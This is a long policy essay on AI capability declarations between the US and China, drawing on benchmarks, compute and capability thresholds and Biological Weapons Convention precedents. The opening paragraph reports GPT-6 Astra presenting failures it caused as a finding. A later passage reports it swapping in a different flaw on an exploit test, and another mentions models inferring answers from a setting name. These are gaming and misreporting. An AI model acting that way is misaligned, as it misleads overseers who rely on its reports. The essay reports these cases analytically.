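In an earlier round, in October, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Ordinary tests miss this kind of mistake, and one that checked only whether the code ran would have given Astra full marks.

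In that round GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65 percent. One release later, the two companies' models were 17 points apart on staff tasks and level on the index. A foreign government that had only the index would have concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were equally far along. (The staff tasks are few, and the graders know what they like, so the 17 points should not be treated as exact either.)

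The index also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software engineering (167). By 23 October Epoch AI had raised Fable 5.1's overall score to 166, presumably because it recalculates old scores as new results come in. Two governments using such an index would have to state which edition they meant, or one might take a two-point rise as a sign that the other had built a more capable system.

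### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. This was the closest thing yet to a declaration of a dangerous AI capability, although it came from a company that was addressing customers and the press as much as governments. Other countries had to decide whether to believe it.

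Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. For some, it instead published a digital fingerprint of its report, so that anyone who later saw the full report could confirm that Anthropic had not changed it since April.

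Outsiders could check parts of this. Once the maintainers of a program had repaired a flaw, any competent engineer, including one working for the Chinese government, could confirm that it was real. AISI got access to the model and confirmed with its own tests that it was unusually capable. The total was harder to check, because by November 2026 Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI had only 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that it had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Outsiders also couldn't tell from a repaired flaw how many attempts the model had needed or how much human experts had helped it.

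A verified flaw has a great advantage over a test score because people can check it without access to the model. Revealing a flaw also requires a sacrifice, because it is useless to an attacker once everyone has repaired it. A company that wants safer software is glad to make that sacrifice, but an intelligence agency usually is not.

The claim also went out of date. In AISI's next round of testing, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI warned that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release, and a declaration that gave only the model's name would not have shown this one.

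Brookings calls the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks between the United States and China. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organizations use the model to find and repair their own flaws. The project grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, but none were Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing therefore had no way to directly test the alarming claim in the announcement.

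A US executive order in June set up a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and encouraged developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access, and the company withdrew the model until officials relented. Asia Society thinks the episode may have encouraged other countries to look at Chinese open models, which the US government cannot switch off.

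### How an exchange could work

Washington and Beijing could design an exchange that avoids some of these problems. Suppose that they agree to compare their best models every three months on 400 software engineering tasks. One side's declaration might read:

> Our strongest finished model on 1 January completed between 60 and 70 percent of 400 sealed tasks, with up to 100 million tokens and three attempts per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 52 percent with the same budget.

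Software engineering is the proposed subject because it is less sensitive than the alternatives. Both governments fear AI's hacking ability, but the American test of it is classified to protect sensitive information about cyber operations. Chinese officials who saw the tasks might learn what American agencies find difficult, and American officials might learn the same from Chinese tasks. Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss, since neither government wants terrorists to get such weapons. But the American tests in that field are secret too. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. A software engineering score would be only a proxy for the abilities that matter most, and the Epoch AI study shows how wrong a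 general measure can be about a particular kind of work.

To prevent leakage, each government would write 200 of the tasks and keep them sealed until test day. It would send the other side a digital fingerprint of its tasks in advance, as Anthropic did with its reports, to prove that it had not changed them since. Both sides would report scores on the two halves separately, which would expose a government that had written tasks to suit its own models. Developers could train on the tasks afterward, so each round would need new ones. If a task takes one expert a week to write and check, 400 tasks take nearly nine person-years, which a government can easily afford. AISI and private organizations already keep test items secret from developers, but no two rival governments are known to have written test items for each other.

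The stated budget makes a low score harder to misread, since the receiver knows that the sender used three attempts and not three hundred. It does not prove that the sender used the tokens well, but the reference model helps with this. Both sides can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on the same tasks. If Washington gets 52 percent and Beijing gets 35, one of them is testing badly, and they can look for the reason before they argue about secret models. The allied network's first exercise did roughly this with Llama. Rivals have not tried it, although they could begin now without revealing anything.

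The range of ten points comes from the number of tasks. If a model's true success rate is p and it attempts n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For p = 0.5 and n = 400, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the score will usually fall within 5 points of the true rate. With ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the standard error would be nearly 8 points, and a fair range would be about 30 points wide. A range also reveals less than an exact score and is less likely to cause a dispute over a trivial difference. Governments have long exchanged exact weapon counts, but none seems to have sent another a range for its own AI's test score.

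Finally, either side could ask for a rerun. Officials from one country would bring perhaps 100 new tasks to a site in the other, check that the fingerprint of the model's weights matched the one in the declaration, and watch the model attempt the tasks. If the state had claimed a success rate of 60 to 70 percent and the true rate were 40, the visitors would almost certainly notice, because the gap would be at least 20 points and the standard error on 100 tasks is about 5.

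A rerun would be much worse at catching a state that had understated its ability, because the hosts could repeat the same half-hearted procedure. The visitors could do better if they operated the model themselves, with the full budget and their own software. The hosts would have good reasons to object, because they would be letting a rival's best engineers study their strongest model, and the visitors might want to take the answers home to train their own models. Even if the hosts agreed, they could keep a stronger model in another building.

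It is also unclear who would do the work. Asia Society finds that China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of advanced models. In the United States, CAISI has the expertise but no regulatory authority. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, although its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI came out in July.

A first step has some support in both countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing for Tsinghua CISS, calls for joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. At Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want the two governments to share testing methods without either side making its actions depend on concessions from the other. Running the same open model on the same tasks would fit that approach, but a right to demand a rerun would create the kind of mutual obligation that MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid. No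 government is also known to have let a rival test an AI model that it keeps secret.

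## Would it be enough to declare whether a threshold has been crossed?

Governments that will not share test scores might still be willing to say whether they have crossed an agreed threshold. They could ask each other whether anyone in the country has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or whether any AI system there could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The yes-or-no answer is the country's threshold status.

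If states declared only whether they had crossed a threshold, nobody would have to compile an inventory or argue about how many H100s an H20 is equivalent to. A "yes" would reveal nothing about a state's methods or how far past the threshold it had gone. The declaration can also address the danger directly, whereas chips and data centers are only proxies for it.

But an answer that gives away so little also tells the reader little. If a rival already puts the chance of a "yes" at p, the answer is worth on average

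−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit if p is one half, but only 0.08 bits if the rival was already 99 percent sure. The line therefore has to be somewhere that rivals are really unsure about, and that place moves as AI improves.

States can set a threshold on a model's inputs, such as training compute, or on its capabilities. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when states might relax a cap on AI training and observes that conditions that are easier to verify generally capture the risk less accurately. The same trade-off applies to declared thresholds, because training compute is fairly easy to define and measure, but other governments fear what a model can do.

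### Lines on training compute

The European Union and California already have such thresholds in law. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and must include the supporting information, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This notice is close to a threshold declaration, except that a company sends it to a regulator. The developer can also object by trying to show, from what the model can do, that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

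California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Washington could draw on these reports for a declaration, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which Beijing would ask about first.

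Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that figure includes later training, they would not count as frontier models in California. Nobody independently checks the numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British systems all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

Proposed treaties use a much wider range of thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a certain amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre sets it at 10²⁷, as do Miotti and colleagues. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would reach each threshold in thirty days.

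| Training FLOP | H100s for thirty days | Approximate power | Who draws a line there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10 | 0.01 MW | Scher and colleagues (monitoring) |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Scher and colleagues (ban) |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 MW | EU (presumed risk); Al Ramiah and colleagues (ban); Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (license) |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW | California (public reports) |
| 10²⁷ | 1 million | 1,000 MW | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (ban) |

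A developer could cross the lowest ban line in a month at a site with cooling equipment like a supermarket's, and outsiders would probably miss such a site. Crossing the highest line in a month would take about a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to hide.

How much a yes-or-no answer reveals would also depend on the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so at that threshold the United States and China would both answer "yes" and neither would learn anything. At 10²⁷ FLOP, both might truthfully answer "no", even about models that frighten people.

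The lines are a thousandfold apart mainly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues say so, and chose a low number because they think that setting the line too high would be much worse than setting it too low. The size of the disagreement is easier to grasp in years. At the 2.8-fold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a thousandfold saving in compute takes

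ln 1000 ÷ ln 2.8 ≈ 6.7 years,

or between four and twelve years across their range of uncertainty. So a model that only just complied with the loosest ban today could have an equal that complied with the strictest in about seven years.

This is also why a fixed threshold corresponds to more capability each year. At the same rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. To keep covering models of the same ability, the Commission would have had to lower its threshold to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. But the largest training runs have also been growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. A regulator might therefore raise it to exempt ordinary models, or lower it out of concern about capability. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms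 or hardware make this necessary, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review" in spring 2026.

Two governments would find it harder to keep adjusting a shared threshold. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless Washington and Beijing both approve it. Each time the threshold is lowered, it also becomes harder to check a state's declaration that it has not crossed it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of the system to fail as the threshold falls.

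Further training needs its own threshold, because a state can start from a model that someone else has already published. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. The run that greatly improved DeepSeek's mathematics used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. The total would be smaller if the chips were used less fully, as is common in reinforcement learning, so the run might have stayed under even this much lower threshold.

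### Lines on capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. This is a serious objection to a capability limit on training, but matters less for a declaration, since a state can train the model, test it and then report, though other states would get no advance warning.

The most developed capability lines are in AI companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Its main levels are High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, has separate thresholds for:

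- AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage;
- AI that can replace the scarce experts someone would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
- AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on;
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields that affect the balance of power.

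For now, Anthropic tests the last of these only on AI research. A model crosses the line if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, if ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set its Critical level at progress five times as fast as in 2024, or at an AI researcher better than any human. A country whose AI research had tripled in speed could therefore have crossed Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's.

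The companies' announcements so far show what threshold status looks like in practice:

| Line | Announced status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: weapons help for people with basic training | Could not rule it out, so applied the protections | May 2025 |
| OpenAI: High in biology | Treated as reached, as a precaution | July 2025 |
| OpenAI: High in hacking | Treated as reached | February 2026 |
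| Anthropic: automating entry-level AI research | Not reached, but hard to rule out | February 2026 |
| OpenAI: Critical in hacking | Could not rule it out | 7 August 2026 |
| OpenAI: Critical in hacking | Reached | 1 September 2026 |

The evidence for the last entry is strong. OpenAI's formal definition of Critical includes a model that can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what GPT-6 Astra did in expert-led tests. It broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. (A suspicious government might still ask whether a browser and an operating system are "many" systems.)

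These attacks were better evidence than the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI distrusted. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public after the model's training data ended. During the test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

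The evidence that Astra is below the Critical level in biology is much weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests in which the model predicts the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. In one, on which viruses can enter which animals' cells, the best score was 0.45, well under the line of 0.75. But OpenAI set that line provisionally, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting it is difficult. The tests are also only proxies for the dangerous ability. OpenAI retired an older test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software setting that each question had a single right answer.

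Anthropic has similar trouble judging whether its models can automate AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research work, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

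A company can also change its own thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July. One clarified the threshold for AI research, because readers could not tell whether it meant doubling the speed of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Another revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. If a state reported "not crossed" two years in a row under rules that changed this often, the two reports might refer to different thresholds.

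### Nuclear and missile precedents

Arms control has used thresholds for decades, but those thresholds were much easier to recognize than ones for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Applying this definition requires no count of warheads, and other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion. The cutoff date also prevents any other country from qualifying later, so India, which exploded a device in 1974, remains outside the category. AI capabilities have no equivalent of the explosion, because a model can cross a threshold without outsiders noticing, and sometimes without its owners noticing either.

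All other members join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, and inspectors have to check that they have no nuclear weapons. South Africa joined in 1991 after secretly building six bombs and taking them apart. When President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in 1993, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to study years of production records to satisfy themselves that all the bomb-grade uranium was accounted for. They could do so because uranium can be weighed and the factory had kept records, whereas a deleted AI model leaves no such material behind.

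The IAEA's threshold is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (The 28 kilograms in the Iran calculation contain about that much uranium-235.) Critics think the amounts are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Still, the agency only had to make this uncertain judgment once, and has since been able to compare material with the threshold by weighing it. Scher and colleagues try to do the same for AI with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, though it will go out of date much faster.

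Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western governments set up in 1987, apply their strictest export controls to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. The payload is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, so the threshold is a proxy for the ability to deliver one. Members have to allow for a missile flying farther with a lighter load, just as an AI model's test score depends on how many tokens it may use. Manufacturers also design missiles to stay just below the threshold. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometers and a payload of 480 kilograms. If states set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, some developers would probably keep their training runs just below it, at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for example.

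Israel shows why a state might refuse to answer at all. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has never officially confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, though outside experts commonly estimate that it has about 90 warheads. Its leaders have said since the 1960s that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" such weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to American officials that a weapon Israel had neither tested nor announced would not count as introduced. The silence probably deters Israel's enemies almost as well as an announcement would, while putting less pressure on its neighbors to build their own bombs and on Washington to object.

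A government with a powerful secret AI system might see the same advantages. Even if it agreed to make declarations, it could interpret the terms as Rabin did, for example by saying it had not "deployed" a system that was still officially being tested.

### What would each answer do?

A "not crossed" is hard to believe because a state that had crossed might say the same thing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has crossed a line. States below the line always answer "no". Let d be the chance that a state above the line also answers "no", either because it is lying or because its tests missed the ability. After a "no", the chance that the state has crossed is

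0.3d ÷ (0.3d + 0.7).

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has crossed the threshold, and the state declares that it hasn't. If a state that had crossed would be 80 percent likely to deny it, the declaration lowers the rival's estimate only to 26 percent. If inspections or independent testers reduce that likelihood to 10 percent, the same declaration lowers the estimate to 4 percent.

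A state can truthfully declare that it has not crossed a threshold and still fail to reassure other states. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages in which it denied having weapons of mass destruction. The United States did not believe the declaration and invaded the following March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles years before the declaration.

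A false "no" gives the declaring state time, and its rivals may reduce their own precautions. They may have trouble proving the lie later, because the state can say that its tests were honest but missed the ability. California's law allows developers a similar defense. It forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A state could make its "no" more believable by naming the model, the tests, the budget and the scores. Other governments could then catch it in a specific lie, but it would have given up most of the secrecy that made a yes-or-no answer attractive.

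A declaration that a threshold has been crossed may be of little use if it comes late. If states declare once a year and a state is equally likely to cross at any time, its rivals learn of it six months later on average. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so by then China might nearly have the same ability. New START's notices of individual changes are a better model than the Vienna Document's yearly exchange. The EU's two-week rule would suit a compute threshold, since a developer knows in advance how large a run it has planned. It would work less well for a capability threshold, because better scaffolding can push a model over it months after the model was tested. Rivals who later learned when the ability first appeared could easily mistake an innocent delay for concealment.

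A prompt and honest "yes" could also cause alarm. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own 17 days later. OpenAI's announcement about Astra had no such visible effect, and American and Chinese officials met in New York less than three weeks afterward. But the announcement came from a company that was about to sell the model and had described its safeguards at length. If an army announced that it had the same ability but not how it would use it, the reaction would probably be worse.

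A state could also declare that it cannot rule out having crossed the threshold. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened security, paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements, and said it would have government agencies test it. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model publicly two days after that. If a declaration system had allowed only "yes" or "no", OpenAI would have had to answer on 7 August with a "no" it did not believe or a "yes" it could not yet support. Allowing "cannot rule it out" as a third answer would have given other governments almost four weeks' notice before the release.

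However, governments could abuse the third answer. A state with advanced models could truthfully say every year that it could not rule out any of the agreed capabilities, and other governments would soon stop learning anything from its answers. States could limit this by agreeing that any state giving this answer must also say which test would settle the question, and by what date. A state might not always be able to name such a test. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed the company's thresholds.

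## What does the Biological Weapons Convention show about declaring facilities instead of stocks?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which entered into force in 1975 and has 189 members, bans biological weapons completely, so members should have none to declare. The yearly declarations they have exchanged since 1987 do not count weapons and mostly cover places and programs, such as high-security laboratories, biodefense research and vaccine factories. A state that declared its data centers but not its models would be doing something similar.

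### Why not count germs?

Bacteria multiply too fast for a declaration of stocks to mean much. With enough nutrients and large enough tanks, a culture that doubles every hour can grow from one gram to about a metric ton in 20 hours, because 20 doublings multiply it about a million times. Making a weapon takes longer, since the state also has to harvest, dry and load the material. Still, a state that truthfully declared one gram in January could have a stockpile by spring, and a state that destroyed its stockpile could grow another from a frozen vial.

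Guthrie (2025) explains that it is hard to draw up a material balance for organisms, like those for nuclear plants, because organisms reproduce and die. Small amounts also have legitimate uses, such as anthrax research. So the treaty sets no limit in grams. Members may keep any organism for peaceful purposes, in amounts those purposes justify, but may not keep any as a weapon. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion.

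The know-how to make biological weapons is harder to reproduce than the bacteria. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

Copies of an AI model can multiply in the same way. If everyone who has a copy of the weights makes one more, 20 rounds turn one file into about a million. Equipment sets the practical limit in both cases, because growing bacteria takes tanks and running models takes chips. A contagious disease such as smallpox is an exception because it can spread from one person to millions without a factory, whereas model weights do nothing until they run on chips.

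### What the forms ask

Members agreed on the exchange in 1986, expanded it in 1991 and last revised it in 2011, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit is the convention's whole secretariat, and in 2022 members agreed to enlarge it from three people to four. By 15 April each year, members are supposed to send it six forms about the previous calendar year. (A seventh, Form D, asked about contacts between scientists, and members dropped it in 2011.)

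| Form | What it asks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Name, address, funding and size of each maximum-containment laboratory, and the kinds of organisms it handles | Details of laboratories at lower safety levels |
| A, part 2 | Aims, budget, contractors, sites, staff and research topics of any biodefense program | Whether the same work would help an attacker |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | Outbreaks that the state chooses to call normal |
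| C | Policy on publishing research and sharing knowledge | Research that nobody publishes |
| E | Whether the state has laws on biological weapons, on trade in dangerous organisms and on laboratory safety | Whether anyone enforces them |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programs since 1946 | Anything the state still wants to hide |
| G | Factories that make human vaccines, and the diseases they cover | Animal vaccine plants and other factories with large tanks |

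The first part of Form A is the closest parallel to a list of data centers. It covers laboratories at the highest of four biosafety levels, where researchers wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets. The definition is clear, and the list is short because about fifty such laboratories were operating worldwide in 2023.

However, the list may miss a lot of what matters. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most of them from national delegations, for *BWC confidence-building measures*. Several said that researchers can do much of the high-risk work in laboratories at level 2 or 3. They also said that modern techniques let a small laboratory do what used to require large-scale production, so floor area and staff numbers reveal less than they did in the 1980s.

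### Who submits the forms, and who reads them?

Participation has risen a good deal. In every year before 2021, no more than half of the members submitted forms. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 submissions in 2023 and 113 in 2024, about 60 percent of the membership. (Shearer and colleagues count 104 for 2023, leaving out second versions from countries such as Belgium and the United States, which send one to the public and one to other governments.) By 12 September 2025, 108 states had submitted that year's forms, and the support unit expected a new record.

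According to a transcript from the United Nations (2025), Daniel Feakes, the head of the unit, told a meeting in August 2025 that only 63 states had submitted forms in each of the previous six years. Another 35 had never submitted any, down from 62 in 2020. About 65 percent of the 2025 submissions were open only to other members, and the public could read the rest.

Few officials seem to read other countries' forms. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about sixty of the people responsible for their own countries' forms. Of these, 29 percent said they never looked at other countries' forms, 30 percent said they hardly ever did, and only 7 percent, or about four people, said they read them regularly. Declarations can't reassure governments that don't read them. However, the sample was small, and intelligence agencies may read the forms more carefully.

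Nobody has measured how complete the forms are. A state may send only some of them, and nobody formally reviews the answers or follows up on discrepancies. Many of Shearer's interviewees worried about errors and omissions. Some are innocent, because governments disagree about what counts as biodefense and the officials who fill in the forms often lack the legal power to demand information from laboratories. Interviewees also thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere.

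Even a state that makes its forms public can leave something important out of them. Around the year 2000, American officials built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to learn whether a terrorist could do so without attracting attention. It produced harmless bacteria that behave like anthrax. The United States had not mentioned the project in its forms when The New York Times revealed it in September 2001. The US government considered the work defensive and therefore legal, but a foreign government that found such a plant would probably have concluded otherwise.

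### What the Soviet Union declared

The Soviet Union submitted forms from the first exchange in 1987, while it was running the largest biological weapons program in history.

The original forms covered unusual outbreaks, scientific contacts, publications, and laboratories that handled dangerous organisms for permitted purposes. Until members added one in 1991, the forms had no question about offensive work, so the Soviet government could describe its research as peaceful or defensive without answering a direct question about weapons.

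Much of the program belonged to Biopreparat, an organization the government set up in the early 1970s, around the time it was joining the convention. Biopreparat was officially a civilian enterprise that developed vaccines and other medical products, and it did make some. Its institutes also worked on turning anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head in 1988 and moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that it had employed about 30,000 people.

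By his account, one of its factories, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tons of anthrax in a war. Its purpose was to start mass production when Moscow gave the order, so it did not need to keep that much in storage. A truthful declaration of its stock could therefore have listed only a small amount, without revealing the factory's alarming purpose and capacity. This supports asking about facilities, as the convention does, but the Soviet government did not answer truthfully.

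Other governments learned about Biopreparat from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials then pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 they visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any work on weapons, but the visitors left unconvinced.

Russia conceded much of this in 1992. In April President Boris Yeltsin banned further offensive work by decree. In May he said that military research had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat. On the new form about past programs, Russia reported offensive work from 1946 to March 1992. That period includes all five years in which the Soviet Union had submitted forms.

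The confession on the Russian form was incomplete. It included little about Biopreparat, and the American and British governments did not accept it as a full account. The three governments agreed in September 1992 to allow visits to one another's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years. The US State Department still reports that Russia has not shown that it destroyed everything from the old program.

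At the August 2025 meeting, Russia's delegate said that the country had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987 and had volunteered more than the forms require. Russia may well have submitted every year, but the first five years show that doing so proves little about compliance.

### Why did nobody add inspections?

In 1991, the year before Russia's admissions, members asked government experts to study whether anyone could verify compliance with the treaty. The group, known as VEREX, examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993. Some were remote, such as studying publications or satellite images, and others were on-site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples. VEREX found that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, but that combinations would help. Guthrie notes that members have not examined the science of verification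 as thoroughly since.

Negotiators then spent more than six years drafting a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would have been legally binding. States would have had to declare biodefense programs, certain laboratories and some production plants. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of declared sites, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. The talks collapsed on 25 July 2001, when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. The main positions were:

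- **The United States** argued that visits would not catch a determined cheater, who could work at an undeclared site, but could expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. It also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.
- **European governments and other supporters** accepted that the draft was imperfect. They argued that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier, and that rules on what inspectors could see would protect legitimate secrets.
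- **China, Iran and several developing countries** objected to Western export controls on biological equipment, which they saw as discrimination against members in good standing.
- **Russia** wanted lists of organisms and threshold quantities. Others thought these would weaken the ban, since states might treat anything below the threshold as allowed.

The American objections were partly valid. Inspectors who visit a declared laboratory learn nothing about an undeclared one, and the plant in Nevada showed how small a secret site could be. But the same objection applies to the existing forms, which involve no visits, and the supporters never claimed that the protocol would catch every violator. CBW Events notes that the group needed consensus to continue, although some delegates wanted to proceed without it.

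Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group has made slow progress. The members' yearly meeting in December 2025 was planned for three days but closed on the first day after they failed to agree on a program of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

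The working group made more progress at its August 2026 session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end, delegates had formally or informally agreed to 93.5 percent of the text of their final report, including the whole section on the forms. None of it binds anyone until they agree to the rest. They still disagreed about economic sanctions, how far new bodies should need consensus, and what future talks on verification should cover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that export controls remained deeply contested, 25 years after they helped to defeat the protocol.

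The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even a successful session would not change that soon, because the draft report proposes another working group to study verification. The members' next review conference, due in 2027, would have to approve it.

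### Are the forms worth having?

Shearer and colleagues conclude that the forms have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. Feakes told the August 2025 meeting that the forms are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". He apparently used "declarations" to mean binding ones that inspectors would check. Some of Shearer's interviewees thought parts of the forms were obsolete, since anyone can now find scientific papers and outbreak reports online, often months before the forms arrive.

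Defenders of the forms make a more modest case. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that filling in the forms had taught them about their own country's laboratories and exposed gaps in its laws. The first submission takes the most work, and later ones are mostly updates. Switzerland argued at the 2025 meeting that the forms would remain important because nobody knows when or whether members will agree on verification. It also wanted the support unit to summarize their contents, which would help because few people read them. In the 2024 poll, 77 percent of the officials said they would see value in discussing the forms together.

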